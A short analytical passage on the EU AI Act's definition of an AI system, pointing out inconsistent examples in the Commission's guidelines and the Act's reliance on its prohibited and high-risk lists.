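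The guidelines also exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, which is much of how Deep Blue worked. Yet elsewhere they list search methods and early medical expert systems among the techniques that make something AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticizes the examples for lacking an obvious underlying logic and magnifying contradictions already in the Act's recitals. This criticism seems fair, because similar techniques appear among both the included and the excluded systems. A company with a borderline product therefore can't just look for the closest example.

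The Act's better protection against covering too much is that classifying a system as AI usually has few legal consequences. According to the guidelines, the "vast majority" of AI systems won't face any regulatory requirements under the Act, which reserves its main duties for prohibited, high-risk and certain other systems. A learning thermostat may therefore count as an AI system while its maker has few obligations. This allows the definition to be wide, but the Act then depends on listing the right prohibited and high-risk uses. A harmful system missing from those lists may meet the definition of AI and still face no duties under the Act.
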